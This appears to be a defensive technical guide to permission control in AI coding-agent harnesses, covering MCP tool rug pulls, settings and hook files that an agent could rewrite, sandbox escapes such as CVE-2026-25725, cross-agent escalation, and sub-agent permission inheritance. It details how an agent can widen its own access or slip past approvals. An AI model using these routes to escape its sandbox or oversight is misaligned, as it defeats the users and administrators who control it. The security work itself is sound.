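A tool is unchanged when its hash *h*(*d*) equals the approved hash *H*(*s*, *n*), changed when the two differ, and new when no approved hash exists. The harness should identify the server *s* by the address or command in the harness's own configuration, because two servers can give themselves the same name. The 2026 specification advises clients not to rely on that name to distinguish servers.

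Assay's *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* (2026) describes a working version of the first steps. When the tool list arrives, Assay's proxy, a program between the harness and its servers, computes an identity for each tool from the server, the tool's name, a hash of its schema and a hash of its other metadata. The proxy stores this identity and uses it to decide on later calls.

A hash detects changes only in the fields it covers. In *hardened-mcp-server*, the developer jkelly-dev1 tested how many fields a hash needs to cover. A hash of only what the approval dialog had shown caught one of eight cases. This is a personal learning project, but the result is consistent with Invariant Labs' finding that the model in Cursor read text the user did not see. The hash should cover the entire tool definition, including the argument descriptions in the schema.

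#### Classifying a difference

Most differences call for a question to the user:

| Difference | Decision |
|---|---|
| None after normalising | Keep the tool |
| A tool has disappeared | Remove it from the context, but keep its hash in case the name returns |
| A new tool | Ask, with the full definition on display |
| A new description, title or schema | Ask, with the old and new versions side by side |
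| A new annotation that makes the tool look safer | Ask, and don't drop any prompts because of it |
| A tool that an existing deny rule covers | Block |
| Any of the "ask" cases with no user present | Block |

While the harness waits for an answer about a changed tool, it should suspend calls to that tool, since the server may have changed the tool's code as well as its definition.

The harness can't safely accept a schema change automatically just because the new schema accepts fewer arguments, even though doing so would reduce prompts. If *V*(*S*) is the set of arguments that a schema *S* accepts, the new schema *S*′ is narrower when *V*(*S*′) ⊆ *V*(*S*). Progent applies a similar test to policies. With tool schemas, however, a server could restrict the recipient of an email tool to a single address of its own choosing. Every call that the new schema accepts would have passed under the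 old one, but all the mail the user sends with the tool would go to a stranger.

The 2026 version also makes schemas harder to compare. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an input schema can now use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, the language these schemas are written in. A schema can also mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`, which makes the harness copy the argument's value into a web request's header, where intermediate machines can read it. This mark exposes the value to more parties without changing which arguments the tool accepts.

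MCP's maintainers decided that clients should treat a tool's annotations as untrusted hints by default and its title as a display name "with no trust implications" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That is reasonable for a title that never changes. But if the approval prompt shows the title, a server that renames "Delete issue" to "Tidy issue" changes what the user thinks they are approving.

The harness should also compare each new definition with the last one a person reviewed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns of gradual drift, in which many small changes, none alarming on its own, add up to a malicious tool. If the harness automatically accepts each minor edit as the new baseline, the user never sees the total change.

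### Approving three tools or the whole server

Suppose the issue-tracker server's original tools are `search_issues`, `read_issue` and `add_comment`, and the harness stored a hash of each definition when the user approved them. At minute 10 the server announces a change. The harness fetches the list and finds four definitions. Three match their stored hashes, so the agent can keep using those tools. The fourth, `create_webhook`, has no stored hash, so the harness withholds its definition from the agent and asks the user whether to approve it.

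The prompt shows the description and the arguments, including the web address that will receive the data, so the user can see the conflict with the denied `web_fetch`. If the user refuses, the harness stores the refusal with the hash so the same definition doesn't cause another prompt. If the user accepts, the tool enters the context, but each call must still pass the call-time check.

If the user had approved the whole server at the start, for example with a Claude Code wildcard rule, `create_webhook` would have run without a prompt unless another rule stopped it. The table compares three kinds of approval and assumes that no other rule applies:

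| What the user approved | `create_webhook` appears | `add_comment` gets a new description | `add_comment` gets new code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole server | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Three tools by name | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Three tools by name and hash | Asks | Asks | Runs |

Approving a whole server means trusting its operator with everything the server offers, now or later. This can be sensible if the same organisation runs the server and the agents, reviews changes before release and gives the server narrow credentials. It is a poor choice for a server from an outside company, because the user can't know in advance what they are approving.

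A harness can offer single-click approval without this risk. When the user approves the server, the harness can record that approval as a list of the tools that exist at that moment, each with its hash. Tools added later still need their own approval.

### What a hash cannot detect

The last column of the table is the same in every row because the hash covers only the definition, and the server's code can change without changing the definition. *MCP-38* lists several ways this can happen. An operator can add a backdoor or redirect requests to a different machine, and an attacker can compromise a software package the server depends on. The wallpaper tool from *ETDI* would also pass if its definition never mentioned documents.

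Fetching the definition again before every call wouldn't solve this, because the server supplies both the definition and the behaviour, and the protocol doesn't force them to match. A `tools/call` request contains the tool's name and arguments but no hash of the approved definition, so even an honest server can't determine which version the user approved.

Invariant Labs recommended pinning the version of a server as well as its tool definitions. For a local server, the harness can do this by installing one exact version and checking the hash of the package. This prevents new code from arriving unnoticed, provided that the package's dependencies are pinned too and the server doesn't download code while it runs, but it also delays security fixes until somebody approves them.

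A remote server runs on its operator's machines, where the harness can't inspect the code, so the remaining protection is to limit the damage. A check on each call can refuse suspicious arguments, and narrow credentials restrict what the server can reach in other services. For a local server, a sandbox such as AgentBound's also limits which files the changed code can reach.

### Signed and versioned definitions

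*ETDI* proposes that providers sign their tool definitions with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the provider issued exactly that text. Providers could not alter a published version and would have to release any change under a new version number. *ETDI* also ties tools to permissions under OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an online service.

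When a harness first encounters a tool, it has no stored hash to compare against, so an impostor could offer a tool under a well-known name. A signature can expose the impostor, but only if the harness already has the real provider's key. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1* puts the signature and the time of signing inside the tool definition, and its published example includes the public key there too. If a harness accepts any key that comes with a definition, a valid signature doesn't establish who the provider is, and an impostor could simply sign with its own key.

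Signatures alone don't protect against rug pulls, because the provider holds the key and can sign the malicious version as easily as the harmless one. The protection comes from the new version number, which triggers a fresh approval. A harness that stores a hash of each definition can trigger the same approval without the provider's help. Signing a definition also doesn't stop the code behind it from changing. The OAuth permissions would limit the tool's access to online services that check them, but not to local files.

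An organisation may find it more useful to sign tool definitions itself. Its security team reviews each new version once and signs it, and every harness in the organisation admits only definitions with that signature. Users then see fewer approval prompts, and unattended sessions can use updated tools.

There is no common format for any of this yet. One proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) described it as open on 1 May 2026. The Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries as recent as 5 October 2026, doesn't include it or any other proposal on signing tools. A separate draft on the website of the IETF, which publishes internet standards, covers signing, pinning and detecting rug pulls. Anyone can submit such a draft, so its presence there doesn't mean the IETF supports it. Even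 if MCP adopts SEP-1766, a harness should compute its own hashes, because a dishonest server could publish the old hash with a new definition.

### Automatic refresh or fresh approval

Many developers complain instead that new tools arrive too slowly. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a post on Cursor's user forum, a developer describes a test server with a tool called `trigger_refresh`, which adds another tool and sends the `list_changed` notification. The developer reports that Cursor did not pick up the new tool until the session restarted, and that Claude Code behaved the same way. The developer argues that the specification defined the notification for this purpose, so a client should respond by fetching the tool list.

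This reading of the protocol is correct, although the 2026 version doesn't allow a tool list to change as a side effect of another request on the same connection, as the test server's list appears to do. The practical argument is also good, because a restart interrupts the agent's work and a developer building a server may change its tools dozens of times a day. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, a code change for the editor Zed, makes the notification trigger the editor's existing routine for reloading a server's tools. Its stated benefits include more dynamic servers and hot-reloading, which lets developers see their changes without a restart.

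Security researchers want a changed tool to go back to the user for approval, while MCP clients are expected to fetch the new tool list. A harness can do both if it separates fetching a definition from admitting it, because the protocol doesn't require a client to show new definitions to the model immediately. The 2026 specification recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. A harness can fetch the list automatically, admit unchanged tools at once, and hold new and changed ones until the user approves them. Users could turn off this approval step for a developer's own test server.

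How many prompts users will tolerate is still disputed. A vendor that rewrites its tool descriptions every week would cause a prompt every week. Combining all of a server's changes into one prompt, with the differences highlighted, would help. So would signatures from the organisation's own reviewers.

Current clients seem to do neither job well, though the evidence is thin. *MCP-38* stated in March 2026 that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. The forum post reports one developer's experience, and both products may have changed since. If the two accounts are right, the tool list stays frozen during a session, and new definitions load at the next start without being compared with the old ones. An approval tied to a tool's name then covers a definition that nobody has reviewed.

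The official libraries help only with fetching the updated list. The Model Context Protocol's Python client, for example, deletes its cached copy of the list before it passes a change event to the application, so that the application can't fetch the old list by mistake. The application's developer decides whether to admit what the application then receives.

Separate scanners and proxies can detect some of these changes. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents a scanner that stores hashes of tool descriptions and reports changes. It connects to the servers only when the user runs it, so it would miss a change during a session unless someone happened to run it soon afterward. It also sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant Labs for analysis, which may rule it out for confidential internal tools. A proxy such as Assay's can catch the change during the session because it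 receives each tool list before the harness does, but only for servers whose traffic goes through it.

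## Controlling plugins, hooks and settings files loaded later

In the code-review session, `edit_file` can change any file in the project. If the harness reads its permission rules from one of those files, the agent could add a rule allowing `deploy` with an ordinary edit. Once the harness loaded that rule, the call-time check would work as designed and approve `deploy`. Anyone who can write to a file that the harness reads for permissions can therefore grant permissions.

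Such files usually hold more than permission rules:

| What the harness reads | What its author gains |
|---|---|
| An allow rule | Matching calls run without a prompt |
| An extra working directory | The agent can reach files outside the project |
| A hook | A command of the author's choice runs at a set point |
| A local MCP server's definition | A program of the author's choice starts on the user's machine |
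| An environment variable | Programs that the harness starts may behave differently |
| An instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` | The author's text enters the model's context in later sessions |

Instruction files influence how the agent uses the permissions it already has, though they don't change what the harness allows. Since `run_tests` needs no approval, an instruction in `AGENTS.md` for every agent to run a certain test program first may be enough to get that program run.

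One condition covers every row. Let *W* be the set of paths that the agent can write, with any tool or command. Let *L* be the set of paths from which the harness, or another program the user trusts, loads settings, code or instructions. The agent can't widen its own access by writing files if

*W* ∩ *L* = ∅

The hard part is making *L* complete.

### Protecting files before they exist

On Linux, Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox built with bubblewrap, a tool that restricts a process's view of the file system. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in this sandbox. Sandboxed commands could write to the project's `.claude` folder. The sandbox made `settings.local.json` in that folder read-only, but it did not protect `settings.json` if that file was missing when Claude Code started. A program inside the sandbox could create `settings.json` and add a hook, which Claude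 Code would run outside the sandbox at the next restart.

The sandbox did not protect `settings.json` if the file was missing at startup. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2, which, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-25725*, protects the file either way. For older versions, SentinelOne suggests creating an empty, read-only `settings.json` before startup. This should work because the sandbox protects the file if it already exists. The read-only setting alone would not be enough, since a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file in it and create another. An assessment dated 6 February 2026 in the CVE record lists no known exploitation.

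Making the whole folder read-only to sandboxed commands is simpler than protecting each file, and it covers any settings file that a later version introduces. The harness still has to write there, because Claude Code saves "don't ask again" approvals in `settings.local.json`, but it can do so from outside the sandbox.

*L* also includes files that the harness never reads. Git, the version-control program, has its own settings and hooks, and it runs the hooks automatically. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) reports that Cursor did not properly protect these files before version 2.5, so an agent could leave a command in them for Git to run later, outside the sandbox. The editor's task definitions and the project's build scripts belong in *L* for the same reason.

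### Files that another agent loads

Cursor can also run hooks from Claude Code's settings files. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the desktop editor could run hook commands from a project's `.claude/settings.local.json` without asking the user to approve them specifically, until version 3.0.0 fixed this. The file might have come with the project, or the agent might have created it. A Cursor user who had never installed Claude Code would have had little reason to guard a file with that name.

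The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described the general problem in 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. After he reported that several coding agents could rewrite their own settings, vendors began to require the user's permission for such changes. But the new checks covered only each product's own files. Rehberger showed that GitHub Copilot could still write to the files that Claude Code loads its MCP servers and instructions from, and the changes took effect the next time the developer used Claude Code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's files in the same way.

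For several agents that work on the same files, the condition has to hold for every pair:

*W<sub>i</sub>* ∩ *L<sub>j</sub>* = ∅ for all agents *i* and *j*

Three agents and their three sets of files make nine pairs, and vendors who each protect only their own files cover three of them. No vendor can easily cover the rest, because it would have to keep track of every competitor's file names. The team that installs the agents is better placed to cover them.

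Rehberger would prefer that agents, by default, propose file changes and wait for approval. As a more practical minimum, he suggests that they ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot. That rule covers `.claude`, `.vscode` and `.mcp.json` without a list of products, but `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` don't begin with a dot, so a team has to add them by name. Microsoft did not consider his Copilot report severe enough for an immediate fix, although he wrote that the company might look at improvements. Forever Security reported another weakness in this area in October 2026.

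### A procedure for settings files

1. **List every file and directory that the harness loads.** Include the user's home directory, paths that don't exist yet, and the files of Git, the editor and any other agents. For Claude Code the list includes `~/.claude.json`, where, according to Anthropic, it records which folders the user has trusted and which MCP servers the user has added. Scripts that hooks call belong on the list too.

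2. **Make them unwritable to the agent.** This takes a sandbox for shell commands and deny rules for the harness's own file tools. Claude Code already gives writes to `.claude` and `.git` an extra check, but `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompt, so an explicit deny rule is safer. The rule has to have the form `Edit(.claude/**)`. Anthropic notes that Claude Code accepts a path rule for the `Write` tool but never matches an edit against it, so `Write(.claude/**)` would protect nothing.

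3. **Fix their contents at the start.** The harness reads each file once, stores a hash, as it does for tool definitions, and works from the copy it has read. It should keep the approved hashes between sessions, in a place the agent can't write. If each session simply accepted what it found at startup, a hook planted in the last session would become part of the approved settings in the next.

4. **Ask again when they change.** The harness can apply a new restriction at once. Anything else waits for the user, and if no user is present, the harness keeps the old version.

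5. **Keep organisation-wide rules where a project can't override them.** They should be outside the repository, in files that neither the agent nor an ordinary user account can write.

Suppose that the colleague's branch in the code-review session contains a new version of the project's settings file, and the agent switches to that branch at minute 5. The harness compares the two versions and finds five differences:

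| Change in the branch | Decision |
|---|---|
| A new deny rule for the `secrets` folder | Apply at once |
| A new allow rule for `deploy` | Ask |
| The deny rule for `web_fetch` is gone | Ask, because removing a restriction widens access |
| A new hook that runs a formatting script after each edit | Ask, and show the script as well as the command |
| A new local MCP server | Ask, and start nothing until the user answers |

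The harness can't sort hooks into those that restrict the agent and those that grant it permissions, because a hook is a program and could do anything. The harness should also ask for approval when a hook disappears, since that hook may have been blocking calls.

Showing the script matters because a hook's definition may be a single line that names a file. Codex asks for a second approval of a project's hooks after the user has trusted the folder. Datadog Security Labs found that this approval covers the exact definition but not the contents of the files the definition refers to. In the tests, Codex did not ask for a second approval for a local MCP server in the project's settings, and the server's code ran before the user typed a first prompt.

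### What trusting a folder covers

When a user first opens a project, Claude Code shows a dialog listing the allow rules and extra directories that the project's settings would grant. It ignores those entries until the user accepts them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they only add restrictions.

Acceptance covers the whole Git repository, except repositories nested inside it. Claude Code stores this trust by the repository's location, not by the contents of its settings files. A team that wants to be asked again whenever a branch changes those files should therefore compare hashes itself or require human review of the changes.

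The file `settings.local.json` normally belongs to the user, so its rules don't need this approval. If Git is tracking the file, it may have come from someone else, so Claude Code doesn't apply its allow rules until the user trusts the folder. An agent could also have created an untracked file, and only the write protection in step 2 guards against that.

A user can also load a new set of files by moving a running session to another directory with the `/cd` command. Claude Code immediately applies the new directory's permission rules, hooks, plugins, sub-agents and environment variables, and loads its MCP servers subject to the usual approval. If the user hasn't worked there before, a trust prompt first lists the rules and hooks that would take effect. Environment variables from the old directory stay set unless the new ones replace them. The model can't call `/cd`, and an administrator can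 disable it or limit which directories it accepts.

Unattended runs need more care because `claude -p`, the command for running Claude Code without an interactive session, never shows the trust dialog. The `--bare` option skips the project's hooks, plugins, sub-agents and MCP servers, but still applies environment variables and some helper commands from the project's settings files. With `--setting-sources user`, Claude Code reads neither the project's settings files nor its `.mcp.json`, so this option is the better choice for a repository somebody else wrote.

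### Organisation-wide rules and mods

In Claude Code, a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other level, so a project can't cancel a denial in the user's own settings. For other settings, a project's files take precedence over the user's, so a project can turn hooks back on even if the user has turned them all off in their personal settings. The user can prevent this for a single run by passing the setting on the command line.

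An administrator can use managed settings, which users and projects cannot override, except for a few security-sensitive keys. Turning on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes managed settings the only settings that can supply permission rules, so a team should first copy any deny rules it relies on from its projects into managed settings. The `strictKnownMarketplaces` option restricts the marketplaces from which users can add plugins.

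Restricting plugin sources is worthwhile because few other safeguards limit what a plugin can do to the machine. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) says that installing a plugin gives its code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, and that the marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandbox.

A mod is the exception to the rule that hooks can't override a denial. Anthropic defines it as a plugin with JavaScript functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process. The effect of its approval depends on how the machine and the session are set up:

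| The mod approves a call that | With managed settings, or a Team or Enterprise login in use | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| a deny rule refuses | Refused, unless the organisation has changed this default | Can run |
| a hook has blocked | Blocked | Can run |
| an ask rule covers | The user still gets the prompt | Runs without a prompt |
| would go to the approval callback | The callback still decides | Runs without the callback |

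The login counts only if the session uses it. A session that runs on an API key falls under the last column even if a Team login is stored on the same machine. Since automated jobs often use API keys, the machines that run them should have managed settings.

Three permission modes change the result in every setup. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, a call that the mod approves skips that review unless the mod can't bypass the approval callback, in which case the classifier checks the call first. In plan mode, where the agent is meant to prepare a plan before it changes anything, a mod can't approve file edits or other calls that aren't read-only. In `dontAsk` mode, a mod can approve a call that only the mode would have refused, so anyone who relies on `dontAsk` to stop unlisted tools should add deny rules for the important ones.

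Managed settings limit only the mod's answers to permission checks. The mod's code runs inside the harness and may be able to do damage without a tool call, so somebody has to review it before installation.

### The dispute over local MCP servers

A local MCP server usually exchanges messages with the harness through standard input and output, the basic text streams of any program. This arrangement is known in MCP as stdio. The configuration contains a command and its arguments, and the official libraries run that command on the user's machine, so anyone who controls the configuration can choose a program to run there. Cantina, a security company, shows how the Python library starts the command.

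OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in MCP. Its researchers began with GPT Researcher, which let users enter the command for a custom server. Any command they entered ran on the host, even when no MCP server started and the user saw an error. The company then ran commands on six live services. It lists ten affected products, three of them as patched. OX asked Anthropic to change the official libraries to run only commands declared in a manifest or on an allowlist, which would protect every product built on them.

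Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. It told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because changing the file "requires explicit user permission", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to make developers responsible for securing their code. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly states that a malicious local server can already run any code because somebody started it, and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox".

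OX and Anthropic agree about what the software does but disagree about who has to check the command. Anthropic relies on the user to check it, which works only where a user is actually asked. In a web application such as GPT Researcher, the person who enters the command may be a stranger, and the owner of the machine doesn't approve it. OX also reports that the coding editor Windsurf could be made to run a command with no user interaction. It lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable too, but says that exploiting them required some user interaction. For those products, the check works only if the user sees the full command and understands that approving it means running a program.

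OX's proposed remedy also has limits. Upsonic, one of the products on OX's list, already had a command allowlist, and the researchers bypassed it through the arguments of permitted programs. An allowlist in the official libraries would need to check complete commands, including their arguments. OX sells products that detect these configurations, and its headline figure of 150 million counts downloads, not exposed machines.

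Still, OX has the better argument about defaults. Many developers will build on the libraries without thinking about this risk. Under the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, a server wouldn't start if its developer forgot the check. The drawback is that developers who legitimately run their own commands would have to declare them first. Until the libraries change, each harness has to show the complete command and wait for approval before it starts a new server. An application that accepts server definitions from the public should allow only a fixed set of commands.

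OpenAI reportedly regards instruction files passed from one Codex run to another as working as designed, a position like Anthropic's. Such files are a reasonable way to carry guidance forward, but if the first run has read a public issue or a web page, the file may contain a stranger's text, which the next run receives as instructions. A team can keep the feature and have a person review the file between runs. If nobody is available to review it, the second run should get no permissions that the first one lacked.

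## Deciding what a sub-agent may do

The sub-agent that starts at minute 20 of the code-review session has a definition file that lists four tools. Someone on the team wrote that file, perhaps months ago and for a different project. The harness can treat the list as a request, which the parent agent's permissions may narrow, or as a grant that applies regardless of those permissions.

### Four inheritance rules

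Let *P* be the set of tools the parent may use, with or without the user's approval. Let *D* be the set of tools the session policy denies, and *C* the set that the child's definition file lists. Leaving aside the issue tracker's tools, the example gives:

- *P* = `read_file`, `search`, `run_tests`, `edit_file`, `git_commit`
- *D* = `web_fetch`
- *C* = `read_file`, `run_tests`, `web_fetch`, `deploy`

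The tool `deploy` is in neither *P* nor *D*, because nobody gave it to the session and nobody thought to forbid it. A harness could combine these sets in four ways:

| Rule | Formula | What the sub-agent gets | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | *P* | Five tools: `read_file`, `search`, `run_tests`, `edit_file`, and `git_commit` with approval | None |
| Own list | *C* | Four tools: `read_file`, `run_tests`, `web_fetch`, `deploy` | `web_fetch`, `deploy` |
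| Subtraction | *C* \ *D* | Three tools: `read_file`, `run_tests`, `deploy` | `deploy` |
| Intersection | *C* ∩ *P* | Two tools: `read_file`, `run_tests` | None |

Copying the parent's permissions to a sub-agent never gives it more than the parent has, but it breaks least privilege because it ignores the sub-agent's definition file. A sub-agent that only has to find out why a test fails also gets the parent's tools for editing files and recording changes. If something in the test output misleads it, it can do more damage than it could with only the tools it needs.

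Under the own-list rule, a parent agent can bypass the session policy by starting a sub-agent. The parent can't call `web_fetch`, but it can ask the child to download a page and report what was on it.

Subtraction looks like a sensible compromise, since it honours every denial the user has written. It keeps the child within the parent's permissions only if

*C* ⊆ *P* ∪ *D*

Subtraction works only if somebody has already decided about every tool on the child's list. Nobody had decided about `deploy`, so the child gets it. Many restrictions leave tools undecided in this way, because an administrator gives an agent a short list of tools and assumes that the rest are out of reach. The problem gets worse as a session goes on, because every tool that appears midway starts outside both sets. While the harness waits for the user's answer about `create_webhook`, a child whose file lists that tool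 could receive it before the parent does.

Intersection has no such condition, because *C* ∩ *P* is a subset of *P* whatever the lists contain. Of the rules that respect the child's own list, it is the only one that keeps the child within the parent's permissions when the parent is limited by omission rather than by a written denial. Because each child gets at most what its parent has, no descendant can have more than the agent at the top, however many generations there are. Under the own-list rule, each new agent's permissions depend only on its own file.

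Subtraction is safe in a harness that treats everything outside *P* as denied, because the two formulas then give the same set. Most problems occur in harnesses where some permissions outside *P* are not treated as denied.

### Permissions that a tool's name doesn't show

Comparing names is only a start. Suppose the session policy lets the parent use `edit_file` only inside the `src` folder. A child that inherits the name `edit_file` without the folder restriction can edit the build scripts. The property to aim for is the one Progent's solver tests when a policy changes, applied here to two agents:

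*allowed*(child) ⊆ *allowed*(parent)

where *allowed* is the set of complete calls, arguments included. The easiest way to get this is to keep all of the parent's rules in force and run the child's rules as an extra filter, so that a call must pass both. For each call the stricter outcome then wins. If the parent needs approval for `git_commit`, so does the child, and the approval has to come from the user. A parent that could approve its child's requests would be approving its own.

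A filter can also limit a sub-agent to narrower use of a tool than its parent has. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a sub-agent for database queries that has the shell tool and a hook in its definition. Before each command, the hook runs a script that rejects commands containing words such as INSERT or DELETE. A word filter is a weak boundary for the same reasons as a deny rule for a shell command, but it can only remove permissions, so a mistake in it can't give the sub-agent more permissions than its parent has.

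The sub-agent also has to inherit its parent's sandbox. If the parent runs `run_tests` with no network access and the child runs it without a sandbox, they are using the same tool with very different permissions. The sub-agent's permissions should also limit how deep the chain of agents may go, how many children may run at once, and which agents a child may start or control.

Intersection should use the parent's permissions, including any that the parent can't use where it is running. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, does this for its GitHub publishing tool. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, a new child can inherit permission to publish if only the parent's workspace prevented the parent from publishing and the child's own workspace qualifies. An explicit denial still carries over to the child. Inheriting the permission isn't an escalation, because the parent already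 had it.

### When a specialist needs more than its parent

Intersection can force a team to give a dangerous permission to the agent most exposed to manipulation. Suppose the team sets up a release agent whose only job is to call `deploy`, and a coordinating agent that reads incoming issues and hands out work. With intersection alone, the release agent can deploy only if the coordinator can too. But the coordinator is the last agent that should have that permission, because it reads text from strangers all day.

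The usual remedy is a separate grant. If *G* is the set of tools that an administrator has approved for this particular parent to reach through this particular child, the child gets

*C* ∩ (*P* ∪ *G*)

OpenClaw has a setting for this, called `delegateToolsTo`. In its documented example, an agent named `intake` can't run commands or edit files, and the administrator lets it hand such work to an agent named `coder`. Several restrictions keep the grant narrow:

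- It is part of the administrator's configuration. The model can't supply it as an argument when it starts a child.
- It names exact agents, and the same configuration must separately allow `intake` to start `coder`.
- It lifts only the denials that belong to `intake` itself. If the same tool is also denied globally, or by the sandbox, or for the person who sent the message, it stays denied.
- Helpers that `coder` starts under its own name keep the grant, but can't transfer it to a third agent.

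If OpenClaw can't enforce the exception on a particular backend, it refuses to run the child.

Even with these restrictions, the grant lets `intake` use the tools indirectly by asking `coder` to run something, which puts `coder` in the position of Hardy's compiler. The administrator should therefore judge the two agents together and decide whether `intake` may have this request carried out whenever it asks. That is probably acceptable for running tests in an isolated copy of the project. For `deploy`, the grant should cover one kind of release, or the user should approve each call.

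A team can also avoid inheritance altogether. The coordinator finishes its work and proposes a release, and a person starts the release agent in a separate session. This is slower, but the coordinator never gets access to `deploy`, either directly or through a sub-agent, and the delay hardly matters for something a team does twice a week.

### What current products do

The products that developers use today don't share one inheritance rule, and several of them mix two:

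| Product | What a sub-agent starts with | What can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The main conversation's tools, cut down by the definition | MCP servers and a looser permission mode in the definition |
| Codex | The parent's sandbox policy and settings | Settings in the custom agent's file, unless the user has changed the same setting during the session |
| OpenClaw | The parent's or target agent's policy, within the caller's limits | A `delegateToolsTo` grant |
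| OpenCode | A filtered copy of the parent's permissions, plus the sub-agent's own | The sub-agent's own permissions |

#### Claude Code

According to the July 2026 documentation, a Claude Code sub-agent without a tool list copies the main conversation's tools, except a few that depend on the user's screen or the state of the session. If the definition has a `tools` field, the sub-agent gets the intersection of that list and the inherited tools. A second field, `disallowedTools`, removes tools before Claude Code computes the intersection. The sub-agent in the example would get `read_file` and `run_tests`. It wouldn't get `deploy`, which isn't among the session's tools, or `web_fetch`, which has a deny rule. Anthropic states that deny rules block in every permission mode.

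Other fields in the same file can undo part of this:

- `mcpServers` can connect the sub-agent to servers that the main conversation doesn't have. Anthropic recommends it for keeping a server's tool descriptions out of the main conversation's context, but it also works as a grant. Since version 2.1.153, an organisation's restrictions on MCP servers apply to these servers too.
- `permissionMode` can loosen the mode. If the parent runs in the default mode, which prompts the user, the sub-agent's file can set `bypassPermissions`. Deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply, but calls that would have prompted only because no rule covered them can run.
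- `memory` gives the sub-agent a folder for notes and automatically enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files. Someone who reads only the `tools` line of a "read-only" reviewer could miss this.
- `Agent(worker)` in the tool list looks as if it limits the sub-agent to starting workers. Claude Code applies that limit only to an agent that runs as the main session. In a sub-agent's definition it ignores the part in parentheses, so the sub-agent can start other types as well. A deny rule such as `Agent(deployer)` in the settings file is the documented way to block a particular type.

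The parent's mode can also override a restriction in a sub-agent's file. Anthropic notes that if the parent runs in `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto`, every sub-agent inherits that mode, even if its file specifies the read-only plan mode. A team that wants a read-only sub-agent should leave the writing tools off its tool list instead of relying on a mode.

Plan mode isn't one of the parent modes that take precedence over a sub-agent's own setting. Under the documented rules, a sub-agent whose file sets `acceptEdits` could edit files while its parent is only supposed to plan. Anyone who relies on plan mode as a restriction should test this on their own version.

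If a folder of sub-agent definitions existed when the session started, Claude Code watches it for edits and applies them within seconds, starting with the next delegation. An agent that can write to these folders can give its next sub-agent more permissions, so the folders belong on the list of files the agent must not be able to change. Claude Code restricts definitions from plugins more tightly, ignoring their `mcpServers`, `permissionMode` and `hooks` fields.

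A project's sub-agent definition takes precedence over the user's own definition with the same name, and either can replace a built-in agent. The colleague's branch might contain a file that gives `Explore`, normally a read-only agent for searching the code, a full set of tools, and the user would still see a familiar name. Approval should therefore be tied to the hash of the definition, as it is for MCP tools.

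#### Codex

OpenAI's *Subagents* (June 2026 version) states that sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy. Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks. Each custom agent has a configuration file that is layered on top of the session's configuration and can set the same options as an ordinary session, including the sandbox mode and MCP servers. In OpenAI's examples, a documentation agent gets its own MCP server and a debugging agent gets write access to the workspace. The documentation doesn't limit these settings to what the parent has, so Codex comes closer to the own-list rule for them.

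When Codex starts a child, it reapplies the changes the user has made during the parent's session, such as a new choice in the `/permissions` menu, even if the child's file sets something else. This is useful after the user has tightened the rules, since the next child gets the tighter version. But the same applies to `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and the sandbox, so a reviewer whose file specifies read-only access may lose that protection.

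Codex handles approvals for sub-agents well. If a sub-agent needs approval while the user is looking at a different conversation, the prompt appears with a label showing which sub-agent sent it. If no user is present, the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. By default, a sub-agent can't start sub-agents of its own.

#### OpenClaw, OpenCode and Deep Agents

According to its October 2026 documentation, OpenClaw applies the ordinary tool policy first and then a layer of restrictions for sub-agents. Whatever the configuration allows, a sub-agent can't use the tools for managing the gateway, scheduling jobs or sending messages to other sessions. OpenClaw rebuilds this layer from the stored session record on every turn, so resuming a sub-agent doesn't remove it. An administrator can narrow sub-agents' tools further with an allow list, but the list can't restore a tool that an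 earlier layer removed. By default, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents down to the fifth level, which is deeper than most tasks need.

Barbaste and colleagues found that harnesses range from Aider, which has no sub-agents, to Claude Code, whose sub-agents can start their own. They also found that vendors copy from each other. For example, Codex uses Claude Code's exact names for hook events and can import its settings. Permissions do not necessarily carry over with the format, because similar files can have different effects in different harnesses, as the comparison of `mcpServers` and sandbox settings above shows.

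Barbaste and colleagues list starting sub-agents among the features of Deep Agents, a harness that LangChain built on its LangGraph library. A team that uses it can find out which permission rule applies to a sub-agent by giving it two harmless tools, one that the parent lacks and one that the parent's rules deny, then having it call both. OpenCode needs the same check because its rule has already failed once.

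### Restrictions that didn't reach the child

In most of the known flaws in this area, the code that created the sub-agent didn't pass on a restriction that applied to the parent agent.

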